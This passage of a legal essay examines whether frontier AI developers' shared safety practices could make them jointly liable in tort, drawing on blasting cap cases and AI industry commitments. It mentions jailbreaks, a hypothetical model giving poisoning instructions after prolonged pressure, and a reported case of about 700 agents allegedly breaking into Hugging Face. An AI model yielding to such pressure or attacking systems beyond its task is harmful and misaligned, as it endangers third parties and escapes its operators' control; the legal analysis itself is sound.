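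An operating board with one person from each member company oversees the Forum, so employees of competitors are in charge, as they were on the IME's committees. At least four of the six directors listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) worked in policy or global affairs, and other people in their companies presumably decide which safeguards go into a particular model. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of about $3 million in the 2025 financial year.

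The Frontier Model Forum mostly produces short briefs and longer technical reports. One of its first publications, in 2023, gave a common definition of red-teaming and case studies from the members. Later ones cover what a safety framework should contain, how to set capability thresholds, how to test a model before release and how to use outside assessors. These documents seem to be advice, since the Forum describes many of them as "preliminary" or "early" and its membership criteria do not require a company to follow them. The members have agreed to work on them together, and a company that adopts the recommendations is following a shared practice.

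Two of the briefs go further towards a common standard. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, from May 2025, describes an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's knowledge of biology may call for more tests or stronger safeguards. Consensus is a stronger claim than similarity because it suggests that the companies compared their views and agreed. But the brief offers only initial guidance on how to tell whether a model has reached the threshold, and each company still judges its own models.

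The other, from March 2025, sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: those companies should share with the public, those they should disclose only to trusted experts, and those they should keep private. The Forum presents this as its members' preliminary thinking. Caution is reasonable because detailed results could help someone make a weapon. Even so, the brief shows competitors working out together how much to tell people about a danger.

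The Forum also influences practice through grants. It manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million project funded by its four founding members and several philanthropists. The fund's first two rounds gave more than $9 million to 23 recipients. One grant helped researchers develop the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions to test whether a model can help solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Safety teams at any company can use it. Companies that rely on the same test may miss the same dangers, even if each chose it separately.

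### A planned standards body

The Information reported in September 2026 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to start a new standards body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine and expel its members, but the companies had not said what enforcement powers the new authority would have.

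According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the authority would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The planners were still debating whether the authority should test models itself. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or the many developers of open models, although a sufficiently capable model could come under the standards later. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would make it harder for competitors, especially open-model developers, to help set the rules.

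The standards would be voluntary, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*. The authority is still only a plan among three companies. If it starts work as described, it will come much closer than the Forum to making safety decisions for its members, because it will define how they should test models and who is qualified to check the results.

### Information about risks

The Forum's members have a written agreement on sharing information, which all of them had signed by March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

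- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and tampering with training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate frontier models
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack

The companies have an information-sharing agreement, but it is limited. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* described the sharing as voluntary, and the companies' lawyers helped define what it would cover. The agreement gives companies a channel for reporting a new jailbreak to rivals, but it does not seem to oblige them to use the channel or to fix a problem they hear about.

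In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The protocols are the most significant of these because sharing them can lead companies to deal with a risk in the same way, while sharing a jailbreak gives them only common knowledge of the risk. The Forum has not said publicly which company shared what, or how often.

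None of the three categories is a count of people hurt, so the Forum's members may collectively know less about everyday injuries than the blasting cap makers learned from the IME's accident figures. But they may hear about a weakness before it has harmed anyone.

In a separate arrangement in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They published the results in August as *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025). Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards so that the other could test the underlying model. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models refused less often but made things up more often. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing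 than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons.

The two companies agreed to the exchange and jointly learned about the weaknesses, but each chose its own tests and decided for itself what to change afterwards. The findings are also evidence of how differently these leading developers had trained their models to balance caution against usefulness.

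### Public promises and safety frameworks

Companies made common promises on testing before Seoul. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and eight more followed in September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), they promised to test products internally and externally before release, invest in cybersecurity, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. Apple signed in July 2024 (White House, 2024).

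The Seoul commitments were more specific. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, using internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats. Each would set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

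The companies agreed to set thresholds, and each could choose its own. The commitments were voluntary, and the text included no penalty for breaking them.

Three competitors adopted safety frameworks separately. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. The summit turned this practice into a commitment by sixteen companies.

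In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The frameworks tend to have the same parts. A typical one lists dangerous capabilities, most often in biological weapons and cyberattacks, and sets thresholds for them. It describes how the company will test for these capabilities, protect the model's trained parameters from theft and limit misuse after release. Many also specify when the company would halt deployment or development, and who inside the company is accountable.

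The frameworks look less alike in detail. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so the companies must have had different strengths.

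Stelling and colleagues found that the companies also had gaps in common. They generally failed to say in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to look systematically for unknown risks. These shared omissions matter more than the shared headings for a comparison with blasting caps, because the children in *Chance* complained about something that every manufacturer had left out. But nobody has produced evidence that the AI companies agreed to leave these things out. The Seoul commitments are evidence against such an agreement, since the signatories had promised to set thresholds and to stop if they could not stay below them.

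The *AI Safety Index* (Winter 2025) made a broader comparison and found an even wider spread. In it, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, graded eight companies on their overall safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, C+, and the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud got the lowest, D−. These grades and METR's comparison date from 2025, and companies revise their frameworks often, so the frameworks may now be more alike or less alike than they were then.

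Some frameworks also take account of what rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its precautions might protect society effectively only if other developers offered similar protection. Both companies were openly treating their own level of safety as partly dependent on their competitors, though neither statement is an agreement. Shared practices can weaken or improve in this way without the companies meeting.

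### The White House Accord

The Accord of September 2026 is the clearest recent agreement among competing developers. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the same short document. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of safeguards:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including any tendency to hack or get into technical systems in unintended ways.
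2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. This may turn out to be the document's most important provision on joint decisions, because it commits competitors to keep setting standards together.

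The Accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Each company will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also "committed to having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that each company will announce a roadmap for its technical controls by the end of December and will aim to have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

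The wording leaves it unclear whether the minimum standards will be the same for every company. "Internal standards" could mean that each company writes its own by a common deadline, as with the Seoul thresholds, in which case the companies would have agreed only on a timetable. It could also mean a common minimum that the six work out in their regular meetings, which would be an agreement on the content of their safety controls.

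The government also played an unusual role, encouraging the Accord without imposing it. The administration hosted the signing and negotiated the dates, but the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that companies face no stated consequences for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

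Executives have exaggerated the industry's unity on safety. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls the commitments "an accord that the whole industry could come to". In Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang describes the developers as "moving together as one". A lawyer could quote both remarks, but the list of signatories does not include Amazon, Microsoft or any foreign developer, and a remark at a press briefing does not show what the companies decided about any particular safeguard.

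### Standards that governments set

Some common practices now exist because of legislation. The European Union, California and New York all have rules for the most capable models, which they identify partly by the amount of computation used in training. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, gives the thresholds as 10^25 operations in EU law and 10^26 in the two American states.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce those risks. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with advice from companies and others, and it was published in July 2025. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that follow its safety and security chapter adopt a safety framework, test their models and report to the EU's AI Office. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI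 signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The EU imposed the legal duties, but each company chose separately whether to use the Code.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Frameworks were voluntary under the Seoul commitments, but California now requires them of these companies by law. The state does not set the thresholds or safeguards, so each company can largely choose what its framework requires.

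SB 53 also requires a developer to explain how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Forum's briefs are an obvious place to look for such practices. Companies may therefore have a legal reason to consider what their competitors have agreed on, even where the law does not require them to adopt it. How California applies these provisions will probably affect practice well beyond the state, a possibility that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) also raises.

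New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

These laws make it harder to tell what the industry has decided for itself. In the DES cases, judges were reluctant to blame companies for a standard that a regulator had largely set. An AI company that publishes a framework in 2027 will be obeying the law, but its threshold for biological risk may still reflect its own judgment, the Forum's consensus, or both.

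### Joint and separate lobbying

AI companies have been much less united in their lobbying than the IME's members were over compulsory labels. The Forum states that it does not lobby, and there is no sign that it has organised a campaign for or against a particular bill. It does advise governments. Meserole has testified to Congress, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer "frameworks and protections" to encourage companies to share information about risks, which is at least a joint position on policy. When the Forum started, Fortune (2023) reported a concern that policymakers might let the companies practically co-write lax rules for themselves.

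The members have usually taken separate positions on individual bills. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU Code or had a testing agreement with the federal government.

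AI companies remained divided in 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally lobbied for a standards body with federal involvement, and the White House considered an executive order to create one. The plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang, two other signatories of the later Accord, publicly opposed it, according to 李. The White House then told the three competitors to reach a consensus on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

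### Capability limits and cryptography

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a much more ambitious agreement, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

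Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he thought perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected using this measure to push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results, because that can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text.

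In this exchange, two competitors discuss in public how to make an agreement. They have not made one, and they disagree about the measurement it would depend on. An agreement would be more like the alleged decision on blasting caps than anything in the Forum's reports is, since the companies would be setting a common rule for what each could build. Its purpose would be the opposite, because its limits would require safeguards, whereas the cap makers allegedly agreed to omit them.

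OpenAI and Anthropic did act together on a narrower problem. Their models had helped find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and private messages, and the companies had told the government. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) says that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research, but the joint statement did not announce a pause.

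The statement was plainly joint, but the safeguards may not have been, since each company could have chosen its restrictions first and then described them alongside the other's. Government officials were also involved. At the meeting on 3 December, members of the task force and all six signatories of the Accord repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". All six companies thus gave the public the same message about a danger, though only two of them signed the cryptography statement two days later.

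## Whether shared AI safety practices amount to joint control of risk

A plaintiff who alleges joint control has to name the safety feature that the companies jointly controlled. For the children in *Chance*, that feature was a warning on the blasting cap. Someone harmed by AI might name a test before release, a filter on dangerous answers or a rule for delaying a launch. The companies may have decided on one of these together and the others separately.

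Suppose six developers red-team their models only in short conversations. One model refuses at first to explain how to make a poison but gives in after several hours, and the user poisons his neighbour. Nobody can find out which company's model it was. To hold all six liable under Weinstein's theory, the neighbour would need evidence that each company was careless in not testing longer conversations, and that the companies jointly controlled how they tested.

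### The best case for each side

The neighbour could first argue that the industry is small. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dominate frontier development. Weinstein thought joint liability might be fair for an industry of five or ten producers. The developers also know about the same dangers, because they have named several in the same public commitments and share jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum. Safety teams at different companies can use the same tests. The Forum gathers reports of weaknesses and threats that a company might never see on its own, much as the IME gathered national accident figures.

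This is good evidence that the companies share knowledge. But in its 1972 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York also asked whether the manufacturers had made joint or cooperative decisions based on what they knew, and the neighbour has much less evidence that the AI companies did so.

The companies would reply that each writes and enforces its own safety framework, and that the frameworks differ a lot. They also compete on safety. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each published the other's weaknesses, which companies that had agreed not to compete on safety would be unlikely to do. Developers outside the group also limit its control over the risk. The blasting cap makers supplied nearly all the caps in the United States, but the six AI companies have less control over the risk as a whole if the poisoner could have got the same instructions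 from a Chinese open-weight model.

Companies can follow a recommendation because they have agreed on it, even if nobody would punish them for ignoring it. This weakens another argument the companies would probably make, that the Forum cannot force its members to do anything. The IME's committee only recommended in 1927 that nobody mark individual caps, yet Weinstein (1974), in *Chance v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Company, Inc*, still found that the industry had made a joint decision, at least for the purpose of deciding where to hold the trials. He had also rejected the argument that the plaintiffs must prove "rigid" control through the association.

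Companies have a better defence if their shared code is vague. *Industry Standards As a Source Of Liability For Trade Associations and Association Members*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, Green and other lawyers, describes two lawsuits in which plaintiffs relied on Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety programme. Under the programme, companies were supposed to make safety a priority and report hazards promptly, but they could choose their own methods. The judges in one case said that this language "paints with a broad brush", and the judges in both cases found no standard that the defendant had to meet. Although those lawsuits were about whether a single company had fallen short, a code that is too vague to specify what a company must do is also poor evidence that several companies jointly decided what to do.

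Many of the Forum's briefs might get the same treatment, since the Forum calls them preliminary. Biddle and colleagues advise associations to write "guidelines" rather than "standards" and to tell members to use their own judgment. They warn that this advice is harder to follow for an association with few members who make interchangeable products, because people may expect more of it. The Forum has only six members, but their models are not really interchangeable.

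### Agreement, parallel conduct and custom

Frontier developers have made explicit agreements about safety, including the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord. Weinstein required an explicit agreement and joint action on warnings or other safety features, but he did not say that the companies must have agreed to omit them. Read literally, his test might cover a promise to red-team.

That reading goes too far, because the neighbour is complaining about something the companies failed to do, and the agreement must have some connection with that failure. The Seoul signatories, for example, promised to red-team for severe threats. If one of them then tested only short conversations, the promise did not cause it to limit its testing in that way.

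An agreed minimum is a harder case. Suppose the six companies agree that an hour of red-teaming is enough for each danger. Any of them could do more, so a company that stops after an hour has arguably made its own choice. But they might have chosen an hour so that none of them would have to spend more than its rivals, in which case the minimum would also serve as a maximum. If the Accord's signatories write their minimum standards for internal controls together, a plaintiff will want to know what they considered but left out.

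Tacit agreement is easier to allege because it doesn't require a signed document. Weinstein cited Richard Posner's 1969 article on oligopoly for this part of his theory. An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each must consider what the others will do, and frontier AI is such a market. OpenAI's April 2025 framework openly linked its precautions to its competitors' behaviour. The neighbour could also try to meet Sheiner's conditions for inferring an agreement. The published frameworks show that the companies have some knowledge of one another's practices, the Forum shows that they cooperate, and they would have saved time and money by skipping the longer tests. She would still need at least some evidence of an explicit agreement.

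Similar conduct has several innocent explanations. Developers can read one another's frameworks, hire one another's staff and use the same published tests. A company that reacts to a rival's launch without consulting the rival is competing. The Supreme Court of California treated the DES makers' reliance on one another's methods as imitation, and a judge would probably see similar red-teaming the same way unless evidence showed that the companies had told each other what they would leave out.

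The neighbour's best chance is to argue that the companies followed an industry custom. She would need to prove that all six skipped long conversations, but not that they had ever discussed doing so. Even if she succeeded, she would only shift the burden of proof to the companies, and she would be relying on remarks that were unnecessary to Weinstein's ruling.

The strength of a claim also depends on what the shared custom is. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored generally put no number on tolerable risk, but that omission is hard to connect to an injury. A child might have put down a blasting cap labeled "dangerous", but it would be much harder to prove that someone would have escaped poisoning if a company had written down its tolerance for risk. A custom of skipping a particular test would be a better basis for a claim.

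A plaintiff relying on the evidence public in early December 2026 would probably fail to prove an explicit or tacit agreement about an omission. She might succeed by arguing custom, but only before a judge willing to take the weakest part of Weinstein's theory seriously.

### An AI counterpart of the 1927 minute

The neighbour's best evidence would be a record of a joint decision, such as the single sentence in which the IME committee's minutes record its rejection of labels on individual caps. An AI equivalent might be the minutes of a meeting at which safety staff from the six companies discussed testing long conversations, concluded that it would delay releases, and recommended that no company require it. The neighbour would also want evidence that the companies acted on the recommendation, such as an internal test plan that mentions it. The record would be more useful if it were recent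 and if the people at the meeting had some influence over testing at their companies.

Minutes showing that the companies discussed longer tests and decided against them would not prove carelessness. The companies could use the minutes to show that they had made a reasonable judgment, as the blasting cap makers could argue they had about labels. The minutes would be much more damaging if they recorded that the longer tests worked and were affordable, but that no company wanted to be the only one paying for them.

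The record of one swimming pool trade association has some of these features. According to Biddle and colleagues, the National Spa and Pool Institute published minimum dimensions for one type of pool and approved a diving board for use with it. In 1974 a consultant told the institute that the water might not slow divers to a safe speed before they hit the bottom. The institute's diving board subcommittee thought safety depended mainly on how the diver moved. The institute knew of very few injuries, so it kept the standard and published a brochure advising divers to steer upwards. In 1991 a 16-year-old, Shawn Meneely, dived from an approved board into a pool of this type and broke his neck.

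Judges in Washington State held in 2000 that the institute had owed Meneely a duty of care. Manufacturers relied on its standards, and it had failed to change them after learning of the danger. In August 2002 the institute filed for bankruptcy, partly to avoid defending similar claims. New Jersey judges had rejected a claim against the same institute in 1987, partly because it could not force its members to follow its standards. The Supreme Court of Alabama decided in 1990 that this lack of control did not excuse the institute from taking care.

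These cases were about an association's own carelessness, so they do not show that its members would be liable for one another's products. Still, a plaintiff would have a similarly damaging record if the Forum, or the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, kept recommending a red-teaming method after its own experts had reported that it missed a serious danger.

The closest public parallel is probably the Forum's brief on biological safety tests, which recommends that companies keep some results private even when they reveal a danger. But the fear of helping someone make a weapon is a much better reason for withholding results than Hercules's argument against labels, which was that they would attract children to the caps.

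A company might also share a weakness with its rivals because they all trusted the same outside tester. Weinstein discussed when a business may rely on somebody else to guard against a known risk. The relevant factors include the other party's competence, the seriousness of the danger, the number of people it could affect, and how easily the business could take the precaution itself. A frontier developer can run its own tests, so it would have trouble defending complete reliance on a shared auditor for its most dangerous models.

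An agreement to take more care is different, even if the companies still take too little. Suppose two drivers who normally do 60 miles per hour where the limit is 40 agree to slow down to 50. Both are still speeding, but neither has encouraged the other to go faster, so the racing cases give little support for making one of them pay for the other's crash. Similarly, if six developers that run no test agree to run a short one, a victim may be able to prove that a short test was careless. To show that the agreement was a cause of her harm, she would need evidence that at least one of the companies would have done more without it. Weinstein did not state this distinction, but it follows from treating a joint decision as a cause of the harm.

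### Industry custom and *The T. J. Hooper*

The neighbour would still have to prove that each company breached its duty of care. The fact that they all tested in the same way does not settle this, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt available precautions, as Judge Learned Hand explained in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day, and one barge from each tow sank off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts of strengthening wind, but the only radios on the tugs were the masters' own, and they were not working. Four other tows had taken shelter at the Breakwater, partly because of a forecast. The master of the *Montrose* said he would certainly have done the same if he had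 heard the evening broadcast.

Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios. Hand accepted that common practice in a business is usually careful, and is therefore evidence of reasonable care. But he denied that it was the measure of reasonable care, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A good radio was cheap and fairly reliable. Since some owners had thought radios necessary, Hand was prepared to say that they were right and the others "too slack". The barges had also been in poor condition, but the owner of the tugs was still liable.

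A developer could therefore defend its red-teaming by showing that its competitors did much the same, and the neighbour could reply that the competitors were careless too. She would want the kind of evidence that Hand had, showing that a practical test of long conversations was available, that it cost little compared with the harm, and that there was good reason to think a company would have fixed or held back the model after seeing the result. The evidence might come from published research, a government institute's tests or the company's own engineers. If it conflicted, a jury would probably decide. In a 1968 case that Weinstein cited, the judges let a jury decide whether warnings printed in packages of blasting caps had given an injured workman adequate notice.

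This evidence can weaken a claim of joint control. The easiest way to prove that five developers were careless is to show that the sixth ran the longer tests. But then the sixth did not breach its duty, at least in that respect, and its behaviour suggests that the industry never agreed to leave the tests out. Differences between the companies therefore make it easier to prove that the worst of them were careless but harder to hold them liable as a group. If none of the six ran the tests, the neighbour would have to rely on practice outside the group, perhaps in universities or in other dangerous industries. She could also quote Hand's remark that some precautions are so imperative that even their "universal disregard" is no excuse, though he did not need to go that far, since the tug owners had no settled custom.

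Developers could also say that nobody knew about the danger when they released their models. Weinstein cited a polio vaccine case in which the manufacturer had no duty to warn of a risk until experience revealed it. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that judges should define the risk broadly for AI. Developers know that a model may pursue goals other than the ones people gave it, so she would treat the resulting harm as foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the particular failure. Weinstein also thought it was enough to foresee the general kind of risk. This helps the neighbour show that the companies owed her a duty, but not which test they should have run. A report in the Forum's information-sharing channel that long conversations defeat safeguards would be much more useful for that, because every company that received it would have had notice of the specific weakness.

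The duty may also continue after a company releases a model. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI with drugs, whose manufacturers must keep watching for new side effects after sales begin. She concludes that developers who red-team a model before release and document the work still cannot ignore the dangers that appear once people use it. So the neighbour could argue that the companies should have tested again after learning of the weakness, even if their original tests were reasonable.

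### Standards that come from government

AI companies might argue that governments had set the relevant standard. This helped the DES makers in *Sindell*, where the FDA controlled testing and labelling. The case about Du Pont's caps for the Army is a clearer example. The judge ruled for Du Pont in 1966, noting that it had no choice over the design or materials. Weinstein contrasted Du Pont's position in that case with that of the manufacturers in *Chance*, who apparently had complete freedom.

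AI developers are currently closer to the manufacturers in *Chance*. California's law mostly leaves thresholds and tests to each developer, so if all six companies left long conversations out of their tests, they could not blame the statute. That defense would be stronger if a government specified the tests. The Accord falls in between, because the White House negotiated the deadlines but the companies must still work out the details of their controls.

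The companies also could not say that the state had imposed California's "industry-consensus best practices" on them if they had written the consensus themselves. A legal minimum does not always determine how much care is reasonable. Biddle and colleagues cite a 1991 New York decision that allowed evidence of a safety custom stricter than the local ordinance.

### Lobbying as evidence

Weinstein included lobbying among the activities that the parties in *Chance* would have to explore. In 1974 he went further, citing the industry's common position on Representative Young's labelling bill as an example of the companies delegating some decisions to the IME. A plaintiff might want to use AI companies' lobbying in the same way. If the companies told legislators in a joint letter that longer tests were impractical, for instance, the letter would show that they had discussed such tests.

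The companies would object under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which comes from two US Supreme Court antitrust decisions in 1961 and 1965. People have a right to petition the government, so competitors do not violate antitrust law merely by lobbying together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. The doctrine does not protect a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit filed only to burden a competitor. Many courts have extended the doctrine to tort claims. In those courts, the neighbour could not recover damages just because the six companies had persuaded legislators not to require longer tests.

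She might still use the letter as evidence. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a trial judge could admit evidence of lobbying to show the purpose and character of other conduct, if it was useful for that and not unduly prejudicial. The letter could help prove what the companies knew or explain a private decision not to run the tests, but her claim would have to be about that decision.

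Excluding evidence about legislation would have seriously weakened the children's case in *Chance*, because their best evidence of cooperation close to the time of their accidents was about a bill. Without it, they would have depended largely on a minute from 1927. AI companies have also left less evidence of cooperation on legislation than the explosives makers did, because they have usually taken separate positions on bills. Their disagreements are some evidence that they have no common policy.

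### AI software as a product

Under strict liability, the neighbour would not have to prove carelessness. But the rule applies to products, and courts have traditionally excluded services and often anything intangible. Sharkey argues that courts should treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a large scale. In 2025 a federal court in Florida partly did so in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a minor who had used a chatbot. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

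In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley announced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. In 2026 Ramakrishnan said that state and federal courts had only started to decide the first major batch of tort suits about these systems.

Treating the models as products would probably help the neighbour less than she might hope. Sharkey explains that most courts judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its benefits, so the parties would still argue about what a safer model would have cost. The neighbour's complaint is also about a test, which is a procedure and not a feature of the model, so she would have to identify a defect in the model itself, such as safeguards that weaken over a long conversation. All six companies would also need to have sold models with a similar defect.

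### Tort scholars on collective liability for AI

No scholar seems to have applied *Hall* directly to frontier developers. The closest arguments are about either a single developer's negligence or market share liability.

Ramakrishnan wants negligence to be the main basis of liability for frontier models. Most earlier writers on AI liability preferred other rules, but much of their work was about systems built for a single task, such as driving. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is better suited to models with many uses, partly because it takes account of benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. Ramakrishnan would also have courts adopt a "malfunction doctrine" to help with the problem of proof. A plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something very like a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of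 legitimate expectations of safety.

This would make it much easier to sue a known developer, but it would help little with an industry-wide claim, in which the plaintiff must prove that every defendant breached its duty. The poisoner's conversation is some evidence that the company behind that model was careless, but it is no evidence against the other five companies unless their models would have complied too.

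Ramakrishnan also expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check their work before anyone is hurt. Sharkey, by contrast, thinks lawsuits reveal information that regulators lack, and that the threat of being sued makes companies keep monitoring their products. Both could be right, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its records, and that prospect gives companies a reason to keep fewer.

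Lior is the most sympathetic to collective liability. She thinks market share liability would suit AI when nobody can tell which company is responsible, because a few large companies dominate the industry, their algorithms are similar, and some harm may appear only years later. Such liability could also encourage companies to track the products they release. She notes that other scholars have proposed making the whole industry behind a particular type of self-driving vehicle pay for its unavoidable accidents.

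Lior's moral basis for these proposals is quite close to Weinstein's argument from custom, though her remedy is milder. She argues that when companies learn from one another's experience and work to the same safety standards, all of them are partly responsible if a flawed product reaches the market. But a careful company ought to learn from a rival's accidents, and it seems odd to make that a reason for liability. A company is more responsible for a rival's product if it helped to keep a safeguard off that product. Lior's argument also assumes common safety standards, but frontier developers still mostly write their own.

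## Proving causation when the AI system cannot be identified

The neighbour's claim assumed that nobody could find out which company's model the poisoner used. If the neighbour can find out, she does not need industry-wide liability. The joint claims in *Hall* failed because the families knew who had made their caps. Weinstein thought a "novel or boundary line" principle need not extend to cases where "traditional remedies are perfectly satisfactory". Evidence that the manufacturers had acted together might still be relevant in a suit against the known maker, but a family could win without it.

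A plaintiff harmed by an AI system therefore has to look for the system's source before she can argue that the source is unknown. How hard the search is depends mostly on where the model was running and what traces it left.

### Hosted models and the California lawsuit

Most people use frontier models on the developer's own servers. The developer usually has account and payment records and, at least for a while, logs of users' conversations with the model. The user often has a copy too. If the police find the poisoner's phone, the neighbour may be able to identify the developer from the name of the app. If another business built the app on a developer's model, that business will know whose model it pays for.

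California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a hosted system of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI itself announced the incident on 21 July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. California does not need to prove what each agent did, because one company was running all of them.

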